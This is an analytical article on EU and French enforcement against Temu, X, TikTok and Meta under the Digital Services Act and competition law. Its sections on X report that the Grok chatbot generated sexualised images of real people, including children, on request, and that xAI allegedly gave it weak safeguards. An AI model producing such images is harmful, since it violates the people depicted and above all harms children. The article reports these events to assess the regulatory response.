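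The tests don't show whether the recommender system spreads unsafe products either. Investigators could find out by buying 200 chargers that the app recommends to new test accounts and 200 chosen at random from all the chargers on sale. If 70% of the recommended chargers failed and only 40% of the others did, the system would be steering buyers towards unsafe ones. Investigators could run this experiment without the source code, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. Unsafe chargers might rank higher because they are cheap, because influencers promote them or because their sellers manipulate the system, and each cause would need a different remedy.

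### The audit nobody can read

The DSA also requires every very large online platform to pay for an independent audit of its compliance each year. An auditor should therefore have examined Temu's risk assessment. But Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). None appears to have become public since, so outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor noticed the faults that the Commission later found.

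The accounting firm's comparison of 23 other reports suggests that an audit might not have settled much. Auditors gave 19 of the services a negative overall opinion, even though only 6% of their opinions on individual obligations were negative, so the overall opinion is weak evidence about any particular obligation. X received no negative opinion on an individual obligation, but its auditors gave it a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open investigations.

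Auditors had particular trouble with Articles 34 and 35, which cover risk assessments and mitigation measures. KPMG attributes the large number of comments on these articles partly to their broad wording, which leaves room for subjective interpretation. For several platforms, the auditors reached no conclusion because the Commission was still investigating. This caution is understandable, but it makes audits least informative about the issues that most worry the regulator. Temu was under investigation from October 2024, so its auditor may also have declined to reach a conclusion.

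Auditors can also approve a careful procedure that produces a bad answer. They often combine checks of a company's internal controls with direct tests of whether it complies. If they checked only that the right managers had reviewed and signed the risk assessment, they could miss that its estimate of illegal products was far too low. To catch that error, they would have to compare the estimate with product tests, as the Commission did.

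### Temu's objections to the fine

Temu called the fine disproportionate. A spokesperson told Jahangir the decision concerned the company's first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Temu said it had cooperated throughout and had since improved its risk assessment and its protection of users.

It is reasonable to argue for a lower fine because this was a first attempt, but that does not show that the assessment was adequate. It is also hard to judge whether €200 million is too much, because the Commission's announcement contains no calculation. The Commission said it considered the nature of the breach, its duration and its gravity in terms of the number of users affected. The fine comes to about €2.17 for each of the 92 million users Temu declared. Temu could point out that its competitor AliExpress avoided a fine in June 2025 by offering binding commitments on failures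 that also involved risk management and an affiliate programme.

Slaughter and May objected more broadly that the DSA relies on self-incrimination, because platforms must report why their services are dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether they have done enough. The firm had already made this argument about the TikTok case, where the company had openly named the risk. It fits Temu less well, because the Commission faulted Temu for playing down a risk and used outside tests to show it. A lawyer who advises a marketplace to write less now has to consider that officials can order and test its products. The firm's complaint that the duty is vague is more convincing, since the Act does not say how many chargers a marketplace should test before it estimates the risk.

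Temu said in May that it was considering its options. One was to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, as X has done with its own fine. Soares's late-November account of the case does not mention an appeal.

### The action plan and a second set of findings

Because a fine does not itself produce a better risk assessment, Article 75 also required Temu to submit an action plan by 28 August 2026, much as X had to do for its advertising archive. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide whether to accept the plan and how long to give Temu to carry it out.

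The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five measures. Temu must:

- analyse the risks of its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce them;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems increase the spread of illegal goods;
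- study how sellers may manipulate its features to promote such goods.

Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. An independent auditor will then check how Temu has carried out the plan, according to Radar Digital's *EU accuses Temu of failing to combat illegal products* (2026).

If Temu's metrics count only the listings it removes, it will repeat TikTok's mistake of using removed videos to support its risk ratings. A better metric would be the share of products that fail a safety test in a random sample weighted by how often buyers see each product. The Commission could check the failure rates with another round of mystery shopping, but it would need Temu's data on what buyers saw to check the weighting.

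The Board for Digital Services has criticised Temu's response, and Soares reports that the company appears to have only partly addressed the issue. On 17 November, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission issued new preliminary findings, this time on Temu's mitigation measures under Article 35. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers.

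Radar Digital reports that Temu asks for safety test reports for only a very small share of its products and often fails to verify those it receives. Temu does not prioritize toys, electronics and cosmetics in its physical inspections. Radar Digital also reports that Temu's moderators mainly check the information in listings and compliance with Temu's own rules, and that their number has not kept pace with the number of listings. When Temu suspends a store, the seller may be able to keep selling through another.

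These allegations require evidence beyond mystery shopping, which can show that an unsafe toy was on sale, but not whether Temu had asked for a test report or how many moderators it employed. The Commission presumably had to obtain much of this information from Temu. Temu told Soares that it "respectfully disagrees" with the findings and had invested heavily in compliance, but hoped for "an amicable resolution". If the Commission confirms the findings, it can impose a second fine.

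### The questions still open

When the Commission opened proceedings in 2024, it also raised addictive design, recommender systems and researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Its investigations into all three were still open when it imposed the fine. In November 2026, BEUC urged the Commission to finish its remaining investigations as soon as possible (BEUC, *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*).

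Consumer authorities have already dealt with part of the complaint about addictive design under consumer protection law. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), Temu promised on 26 November to remove games that users had to play before they could shop, such as "spin the wheel", and to stop pressuring buyers with messages like "almost sold out". National authorities in Belgium, Germany and Ireland led the case, which began in November 2024. Anyone can open the app and check whether "spin the wheel" is gone. The Commission could still pursue Temu under the DSA for its past design or for features that the promises do not cover.

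The recommender investigation is about transparency. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and BEUC complained in 2024 that Temu had not. Even a clear explanation would not show whether the system favours unsafe goods. The action plan now requires Temu to examine this itself, more than two years after the Commission first asked how the system works.

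## X's recommender system and Grok: Brussels and Paris

The European Commission and the Paris authorities are both investigating X, Elon Musk's social media platform, with very different powers. The Commission can demand information under the DSA and impose fines. The Paris case is criminal, so police can search offices and individuals could go to prison. Both investigations began with the platform and its algorithm and later expanded to include Grok, an AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to undress people in photographs, including children.

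The Commission has finished only the part of its case that led to the €120 million fine. It has not decided whether X's recommender system breaks the law.

| Investigation | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: badge, advertising archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | Fine in December 2025, remedies accepted in July 2026, appeal pending |
| Commission: risk assessment and recommender system | December 2023 | No final decision |
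| Commission: Grok | January 2026 | No final decision |
| Paris: algorithm, later also Grok | Early 2025 | With investigating judges since May 2026 |

### How the Commission proved the three breaches

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) contains the evidence for each breach. According to Harbor Legal's *DSA's First Major Fine*, the badge accounted for €45 million of the fine and the advertising archive for €35 million, which leaves €40 million for obstructing researchers.

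To prove that the blue badge was deceptive, the Commission compared what the badge promised with what X did. The badge looked almost the same as in 2009, when Twitter introduced it for people whose identity it had confirmed. X told the Commission how many applications its staff reviewed and how many people reviewed them. Even if those people did nothing else for 40 to 60 hours a week, they could have spent no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each account. X also admitted that it had never tested how users understood the word "verified". A former Twitter employee confirmed in an interview that staff had warned decision-makers about confusion and impersonation before the paid badge launched.

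X's ranking system came up only once in this part of the case. Replies from paying subscribers appear higher under other people's posts, and the Commission argued that this made the badge more misleading. The Commission learned about the higher placement from X's help page.

For the advertising archive, the Commission relied mainly on its own tests. X blamed its technical architecture for the 200-second wait for each report. The Commission's testers sent the 100 status checks in quick succession and got accurate reports in 15 seconds. They also requested the same report on a large advertiser in Germany twice. It listed more than 260 advertisements in May 2024 but none in June, although some of the advertisements were less than a year old and should still have been there.

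X must also let researchers' software search the archive directly. The Commission tried this repeatedly and got an error message, even after paying for a $100 monthly subscription. X blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission adopted its preliminary findings. X also cited its independent auditors' positive conclusion on the archive, but that conclusion is hard to take seriously because the auditors had written that they could not get this direct access to work either.

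The third breach rested largely on how X handled researchers' requests, as Fabbri describes. Between August and November 2023, researchers had little choice but to buy commercial access for up to $5,000 or write to an email address that X had not publicised. X approved none of the requests sent there during those months. It then introduced an application form but approved nobody until 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it.

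X's terms also ban scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. The Commission considered scraping necessary for research into how X's recommender system works. This breach kept out researchers who might have produced evidence for the unfinished case.

On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Outsiders can check much of the result by timing how long the archive takes to produce a report or by applying for data.

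### Who counts as the provider of X

X disputed both the breaches and who was responsible for them. The Commission had designated only X's Irish subsidiary under the DSA, and X argued that nobody else could be liable. The Commission at first treated Musk and all the companies he controlled, including SpaceX, as the provider. In its final decision, it narrowed this to the Irish subsidiary, two holding companies and Musk. It cited ownership records and his own posts announcing changes to the badge as evidence of his control. Musk did not answer the preliminary findings.

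The definition matters because the maximum fine depends on the provider's worldwide turnover. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which develops Grok and owns X, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired article. In the fine decision, the Commission presumed, as competition law does, that a company controls any subsidiary it wholly owns. It could use the same reasoning to include SpaceX, which would raise the maximum fine in the Grok case considerably.

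### X's appeal and the US government

X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Besides its complaints about the evidence room, X accused the Commission of running a biased and superficial investigation. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its defence, and the Commission replied only that it would examine X's points carefully and remained available for discussions. On 28 November X's new lawyers asked to see the file. The Commission refused and fined X a week after the request.

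X also had some support from a German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which told the Commission early in the investigation that X explained the badge transparently on its help pages and that press coverage should have made people aware of the change. The Commission replied that this assessment was cursory and that the Bundesnetzagentur had itself encouraged the Commission to verify it. The Commission found that the explanation was three clicks away from the feed, and it cited a survey in which more than half of respondents still thought the badge required proof of identity. The German view is awkward for the Commission, but publishing an explanation doesn't show that people have read it.

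X's free speech argument is weak in this case. The company said the Commission was trying to impose a particular verification method, which would violate X's and its users' freedom of expression. But the Commission did not require X to verify anyone, and none of the three breaches concerned what people may say. The argument would be stronger in the recommender case, where an order to change the ranking would affect whose posts people see.

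The US government has treated the fine as an attack on American companies and free speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to intervene in both appeals (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). Unlike an EU member state, the United States has to convince the court that it has an interest in the result.

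A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had a "solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Musk had reacted to the fine by calling for the EU to be abolished, and X blocked the Commission's advertising account (EU Law Radar, *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*). X said the Commission had misused an advertising tool.

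The effect of this pressure is unclear. The Commission opened the Grok case about a month after the travel bans, so it was still willing to act. But the recommender case has been open for almost three years without a decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether the delay is due to politics or the difficulty of the evidence.

### The demand for the recommender system's records

The Commission stepped up the recommender case on 17 January 2025. It asked X to provide internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It also requested access to some of X's technical interfaces so that its staff could retrieve data directly and study content moderation and how accounts go viral. It also issued a retention order requiring X to keep documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of the year.

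A simplified ranking system shows why the Commission would want records of future changes. Suppose the system predicts how likely a user is to like or reply to a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
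| Before the change | Like 1, reply 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| After the change | Like 1, reply 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

An engineer has changed one weight, and the post that provokes more replies now ranks above the one that people like more. A test account might show that the feed had changed, but not whether an engineer had changed a weight, the model had learned from new behaviour, or people had posted different things. A dated record of the weight change could settle this, and related messages might show who asked for it and why.

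A retention order cannot, however, preserve a decision that nobody wrote down. If X deleted a file, investigators might find out only from a former employee or from another document that mentioned it.

In January 2026 the Commission extended the order until the end of 2026 and made clear that it covered documents about Grok. If the investigations continue into 2027, as seems likely, the Commission will need to extend the order again. What X handed over in response to the January 2025 demands is not public. The fine decision does not describe it, because the Commission kept the recommender system in a separate case.

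### Grok and the risk reports that left it out

X's users could alter a photograph of a real person by giving Grok a short request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which spread on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, extrapolated this figure from a sample of 20,000 images, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. The figure is therefore an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even a much lower number would be serious, since a single such image can be illegal.

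On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. X had already restricted the image tool, and the Commission did not order emergency measures but kept that option open. It also extended its older case on X's recommender system to cover the announced switch to one based on Grok. Investigators may therefore face some of the same technical questions about the chatbot and the feed.

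X had published three annual risk reports by the time Vergnolle studied them, and none assessed Grok. Product tests could show that Temu had underestimated a risk, but X had given no estimate of Grok's risks to test.

The omission is easy to prove because the reports are public, so the dispute is likely to be about whether the DSA required X to include Grok. Article 34 covers risks from the design or functioning of a platform and its "related systems", including algorithmic ones. It also requires companies to do a new assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

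Her conclusion is easiest to accept when a user asks Grok to undress someone in a reply on X and Grok posts the picture in the same thread, because the platform then supplies the photograph, the tool and the audience. If someone instead makes the picture in a separate Grok app and emails it to a friend, X could reasonably argue that its social network played no part. If that person posts the picture on X, the platform must deal with the risk that it spreads, but it is less clear that X must also assess the app that made it.

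The corporate structure offers X little help. X told the Commission in 2025 that X Corp. and the developer of Grok were sister companies under X.AI Holdings, and the Commission had already treated that parent as part of the provider of X when it imposed the fine. X also had warning of the Commission's interest in the subject, because the Commission sent it a request in March 2024 for information about the risks of spreading content made with generative AI. X answered in April.

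Vergnolle found a related weakness in what X did assess. In its reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling their access to the platform. But a child without an account can still be a victim of Grok, because someone else can upload a photo of the child. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item", saying that X's controls were managing the risk.

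Those controls appear limited. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. The team's size would be relevant evidence if the Commission had to decide whether X's mitigation measures were adequate, though it does not prove that safeguards failed, since software does most of the filtering.

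xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company sued a user whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. This defence is reasonable if someone spent hours defeating a strong filter, but much less convincing if a simple request was enough, as it often was during the scandal. Investigators could test this without the model's code by sending it a fixed set of requests and recording how many it refused. Because xAI can change the model at any time, they would also need its earlier versions, or at least records of its past answers. The retention order may help to preserve these.

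### The criminal investigation in Paris

The Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, according to *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026). One member, Éric Bothorel, suspected that X had manipulated its algorithm in a way that allowed foreign interference in French politics. In July 2025 the office gave the investigation to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The suspected offences were distorting the operation of an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organised group.

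The first charge is unusual in a case about a recommender system because French courts have mainly seen it in hacking cases, where an outsider interferes with somebody else's computer. Prosecutors may have to explain how a company can unlawfully distort a system that it owns and is free to redesign. They would probably need evidence that somebody deliberately changed the ranking for a hidden purpose. The Commission does not have to prove such a purpose in its own case.

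X said in July 2025 that the French authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all users' posts. It refused, saying it had a legal right to. The company denied manipulating the algorithm, called the investigation politically motivated, and argued that it threatened users' privacy and free speech. It also objected to the "organised group" label, which gives French police wider powers, including wiretapping.

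In January 2026, prosecutors extended their existing investigation to Grok after Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, told them about thousands of sexual deepfakes. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Vergnolle cites a March Le Monde article describing a further suspicion that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. Such a motive would matter in a criminal trial but would be hard to prove without private messages or witnesses.

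French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists further suspicions, including that X boosted far-right content and that Grok had posted Holocaust denial. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political theatre. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

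On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had handed the case to investigating judges, who direct the most complex criminal investigations in France. It asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This status requires serious or consistent evidence and makes a person a formal suspect, but it need not lead to a trial. If Musk stays away again, the judges can issue a warrant that gives him the same status, so his absence can delay the case but will not necessarily stop it.

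### The dispute over the experts

X said that the experts who were to analyse its algorithm in France included David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi. Chavalarias is a mathematician who directs the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris. He had led a campaign to help people leave X for other platforms, and X argued that this made a fair analysis impossible. It objected to Panahi because the two men had worked together. Panahi denied any involvement in the investigation.

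The objection to Chavalarias is reasonable, because a company can doubt that someone who has publicly urged people to leave its platform will interpret ambiguous results neutrally, even if he may be an excellent researcher. Anyone analyzing a recommender system must decide which accounts count as political, which period to study and how much extra visibility counts as manipulation. Two competent people could make these choices differently and reach different conclusions from the same data.

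Bias is easier to control when others can repeat the work. The Commission used a study from the same institute to show that advertisements were missing from X's archive. X objected that the sample, 151 French users and 250 advertisements, was too small. The Commission replied that a second, larger sample gave a similar result, with only 5,768 of 11,045 advertisements in the archive. The Commission had also run its own test in Germany, so even a reader who distrusted the institute could accept the finding.

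When an expert studies confidential code and data for a criminal court, other researchers can't repeat the analysis, so it is much harder to check and the choice of expert matters more. One solution would be to give the same data to two teams, including one chosen by X, and have them agree on the method before they see any results. French procedure already partly provides for this, since a person under formal investigation can ask the judge to add an expert of their choice. Taking part in the case would give X a better chance to contest the analysis, but X would also have to accept that outsiders may examine its system.

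The Commission's check of outside experts' contracts could reveal that an expert depends on the company for money, but not that the expert has campaigned against it, which was X's complaint.

X also has reason to question the prosecutors' restraint. In a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). Her office had already made the same request officially, but arguing for it in a book while judges are still considering it makes it easier for X to portray the investigation as a personal campaign. The decision is now up to the judges, who must look for evidence in a suspect's favour as well as against him.

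### What each authority obtained

The Commission's milder powers have produced more visible results. X answered all six simple requests for information, although it could not have been fined for ignoring them. Its answers included the staffing figures behind the estimate of 53 to 79 seconds and the admission about the slow archive. Answering a regulator lets a company argue its side and perhaps avoid a harsher demand, while a suspect in a criminal case has much more reason to stay silent.

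Police can find evidence in a criminal search that a company might not volunteer, because they can take phones, computers and messages before anyone has selected what to disclose. But they searched an office in Paris, while X develops its recommender system in the United States. The office might hold emails about French politics or complaints from users, but is less likely to hold the training data or records of engineers' experiments. French judges would need X's cooperation or help from American authorities to obtain those, and the US government has been backing X in its dispute with Brussels.

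The criminal case also puts more pressure on individuals. Musk could leave the companies to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but if French judges issue a warrant for him, he may have to think about where he travels. The pressure may not help anyone understand the algorithm, and it may make X's engineers less willing to talk.

Evidence about Grok is easier to collect than evidence about the feed. Grok posted many of its images in public, where anyone could save them with the requests that produced them. To show that the recommender system favours a political party, investigators would have to compare what many people saw and rule out that the party's posts were simply more popular. The Grok case began two years later, but the Commission may well be able to finish it first.

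American courts may provide some of the missing documents. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp., alleging that they had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. According to Le Fil IA, the complaints cite safety instructions to "assume good faith" and not to treat "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. The states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, which could not act on 90% of them. The companies can contest these allegations, but if the cases proceed, the states can demand internal documents, and some may become public, as TikTok's did in earlier US lawsuits.

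## Interim measures: TikTok Lite and AI assistants on WhatsApp

The European Commission took almost two years to fine X, and its case on TikTok's feed may last much longer. The conduct under investigation can continue in the meantime unless the Commission uses interim measures to stop or change it. The Commission threatened TikTok with such measures under the DSA in 2024 and imposed them on Meta under competition law in 2026, without needing to examine an algorithm in either case.

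### Serious damage and irreparable harm

Article 70 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows interim measures only in cases of urgency "due to the risk of serious damage" to users. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence so far points to one, though a full investigation might show otherwise. The order must have an end date, but the Commission can renew it.

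EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes specific duties on the largest digital companies, both set a higher bar for interim measures. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* contains the DMA's test.

| Law | Who or what must be at risk | Harm required | Breach required, prima facie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 70 | Users of the platform | Serious | Any duty under the DSA |
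| Competition law, Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 | Competition | Serious and irreparable | Competition rules |
| DMA, Article 24 | Business users or end users | Serious and irreparable | Articles 5, 6 or 7 |

Whether a law requires damage to be "irreparable" could decide a case. Suppose a shopping app adds a lottery that leads thousands of people to spend more than they can afford. The damage is serious, but the company could refund them later. The Commission could try to stop the lottery under the DSA, but under the other two laws the company would have a good defence, because refunds are possible. The difference may be smaller in practice, because *DSA Recital 142* gives one purpose of interim measures as avoiding developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. A company could ask a court to interpret Article 70 according to that purpose.

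### TikTok Lite, day by day

In spring 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators or inviting friends, and exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to spend on TikTok. The Commission feared that this rewards programme would encourage addictive behaviour, and suspected that TikTok had no effective way of keeping children out.

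On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment that the DSA requires before the launch of a feature likely to have a critical impact. It gave TikTok 24 hours to send the assessment and until 26 April to provide further information (European Commission, *Commission asks TikTok for more details on risk assessment*, 2024). TikTok missed the 24-hour deadline.

On Monday 22 April the European Commission (2024) opened formal proceedings against TikTok and repeated its request as a binding decision, so TikTok now risked a fine if it did not answer. The assessment was due by 23 April and the rest by 3 May. The Commission also told TikTok that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU until someone had assessed its safety. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension.

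TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April, a week after the first request. It later promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). It was the first DSA case to close. TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law, as Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* reported. But if TikTok brought the programme back, the Commission would only have to show that it had broken its promise.

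### Why the missing document mattered

The Commission asked TikTok for the assessment and did not receive it, which was enough to make a plausible case that TikTok had skipped it. To prove that the rewards caused addiction, the Commission would have needed to compare similar users with and without them, and to get TikTok or a court to accept a definition of addiction. The programme was only weeks old, so nobody could have measured its long-term effects. Waiting for that evidence might have allowed the damage that an early order is supposed to prevent.

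A company can breach the law by failing to write a report about a harmless feature, so the Commission could not rely on the missing document alone and still had to argue that users risked serious damage. It pointed to the design, which paid people to keep watching, and to the lack of any evidence that TikTok had checked the effects. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, said the Commission was ready to act unless TikTok provided "compelling proof of its safety", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). The Commission could not shift the burden of proof this way in a final decision. The demand was reasonable for a short pause, because the law required TikTok to check the effects first and users would have lost little more than some vouchers.

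TikTok's possible defence was that the law did not require it to carry out a separate assessment before the launch, a position the European Commission (2024) recorded in its official summary of the case. TikTok also said it had made a preliminary assessment, dated 31 March 2024. Mateescu's request for access to that assessment, *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, gives the assessment's title as "Critical Impact Risk Assessment". If TikTok had such a document, it is hard to understand why it missed the first deadline.

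The defence would have made addiction the issue again. TikTok needed a full assessment only if the rewards were likely to have a critical impact, so the Commission would have had to explain why they were. It could have done this by showing that harm was likely, without finding a user who had become addicted.

The Commission might have made a similar argument about Grok, which X's published risk reports left out. The harm was already visible, but X had restricted the image tool before the Commission opened proceedings, which made an emergency order harder to justify. A company that backs down quickly can avoid both an order and a court ruling on the legal question.

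### Italy acts first on WhatsApp

Meta's concessions were not enough to avoid an order. The dispute concerned the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a company's software exchange messages with WhatsApp users. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) traces the API's history from the text of the Commission's decision. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. An AI assistant called Luzia joined in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity. From November 2024, the assistants' providers paid nothing for replies to users.

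On 15 October 2025 Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, leaving Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November it widened that case to cover the new terms, and in December, before existing assistants had to leave, it imposed interim measures, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes. Having an open case allowed the authority to move quickly, but its order covered only Italy.

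The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and sent Meta its objections on 9 February 2026. It initially left Italy out because of the national order there, according to its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* gave the Commission only a "bronze medal" for speed. In April the Commission added Italy to its case, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

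By then Meta had changed its policy. From 4 March it let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee of 4.90 to 13.23 cents per message, depending on the user's country. A user who receives ten replies a day would cost the assistant's developer about €15 to €40 a month. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed commitments, but on 9 June the Commission ordered it to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October.

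### How the Commission rejected Meta's arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

The first argument would normally have been strong. Under the 1998 Bronner judgment, a dominant company has to share its infrastructure with rivals only if strict conditions are met, including that the rivals cannot do without it. ChatGPT and its competitors can reach users through their own apps and websites. But in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice dropped this condition for infrastructure that a company developed for others to use. The Commission applied the new rule because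 Meta had built the interface for other businesses and had already let the assistants in. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that no other cites the Android Auto judgment.

The Commission also held that Meta could no longer claim that sharing would weaken its incentive to invest, since it had already decided to invest and to open the interface. That reasoning is fair for this interface, but the next company that builds one may respond to the case by keeping rivals out from the beginning.

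Meta's own conduct weakened its technical argument. It had carried the assistants' messages for more than two years, readmitted the assistants for a fee and then offered them a free month. A fee could be consistent with the argument, because it can pay for extra capacity or discourage heavy use, but Meta would need figures on traffic and costs to show that its price was related to either. Meta holds those figures, and the Commission can demand them in the main investigation. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for the changes. She stressed that the order only required Meta to return to what it had been doing until January, which needed no new engineering.

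### The forecast of irreparable harm

To show irreparable harm, the Commission had to predict what would happen to the market while it investigated. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes a growing market in which small companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones. An assistant shut out of WhatsApp loses users and their data, which could help improve it, while Meta AI keeps access to both. If this continued for several years, some rivals might leave the market, and a final decision against Meta could not bring them back.

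The Commission could act before a competitor failed. Its previous order of this kind, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, had established that its power also covers harm that builds up gradually, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026). But the forecast of harm is more convincing for a small company like Luzia, which might depend heavily on WhatsApp, than for ChatGPT, which would survive without it. Meta focused on the larger companies. It complained that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach", as quoted in Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

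The order lasts until the Commission closes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta had five working days to comply. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Three years is a long time for a temporary order in a market that changes so quickly. If Meta wins, it may have no practical way to collect the fees it could have charged.

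Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The firm represents Meta, which may influence its criticisms of the DSA in the TikTok and Temu cases. An earlier case gives Meta some hope. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales. Within months the court suspended them because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable, according to Steptoe. The Commission later withdrew the order.

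### Whether to use the power more under the DSA

The Commission does not appear to have ever ordered interim measures under the DSA. It came closest with TikTok Lite, where TikTok conceded on the day its arguments were due. The Meta order rests on competition law instead. The DMA didn't fit that case either because, as Steptoe points out, its duty to open messaging services benefits rival messaging companies, not AI assistants.

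The best argument for using the power more is that DSA cases take so long. The Commission needed almost two years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. Carla Farinhas, a researcher cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, argues that long investigations into digital markets let harmful practices become so entrenched that a final decision cannot reverse their effects. She is writing about competition, but a child's lost sleep or illness is no easier to reverse. Other regulators have acted faster. For example, Italy's data protection authority used emergency powers against ChatGPT in 2023.

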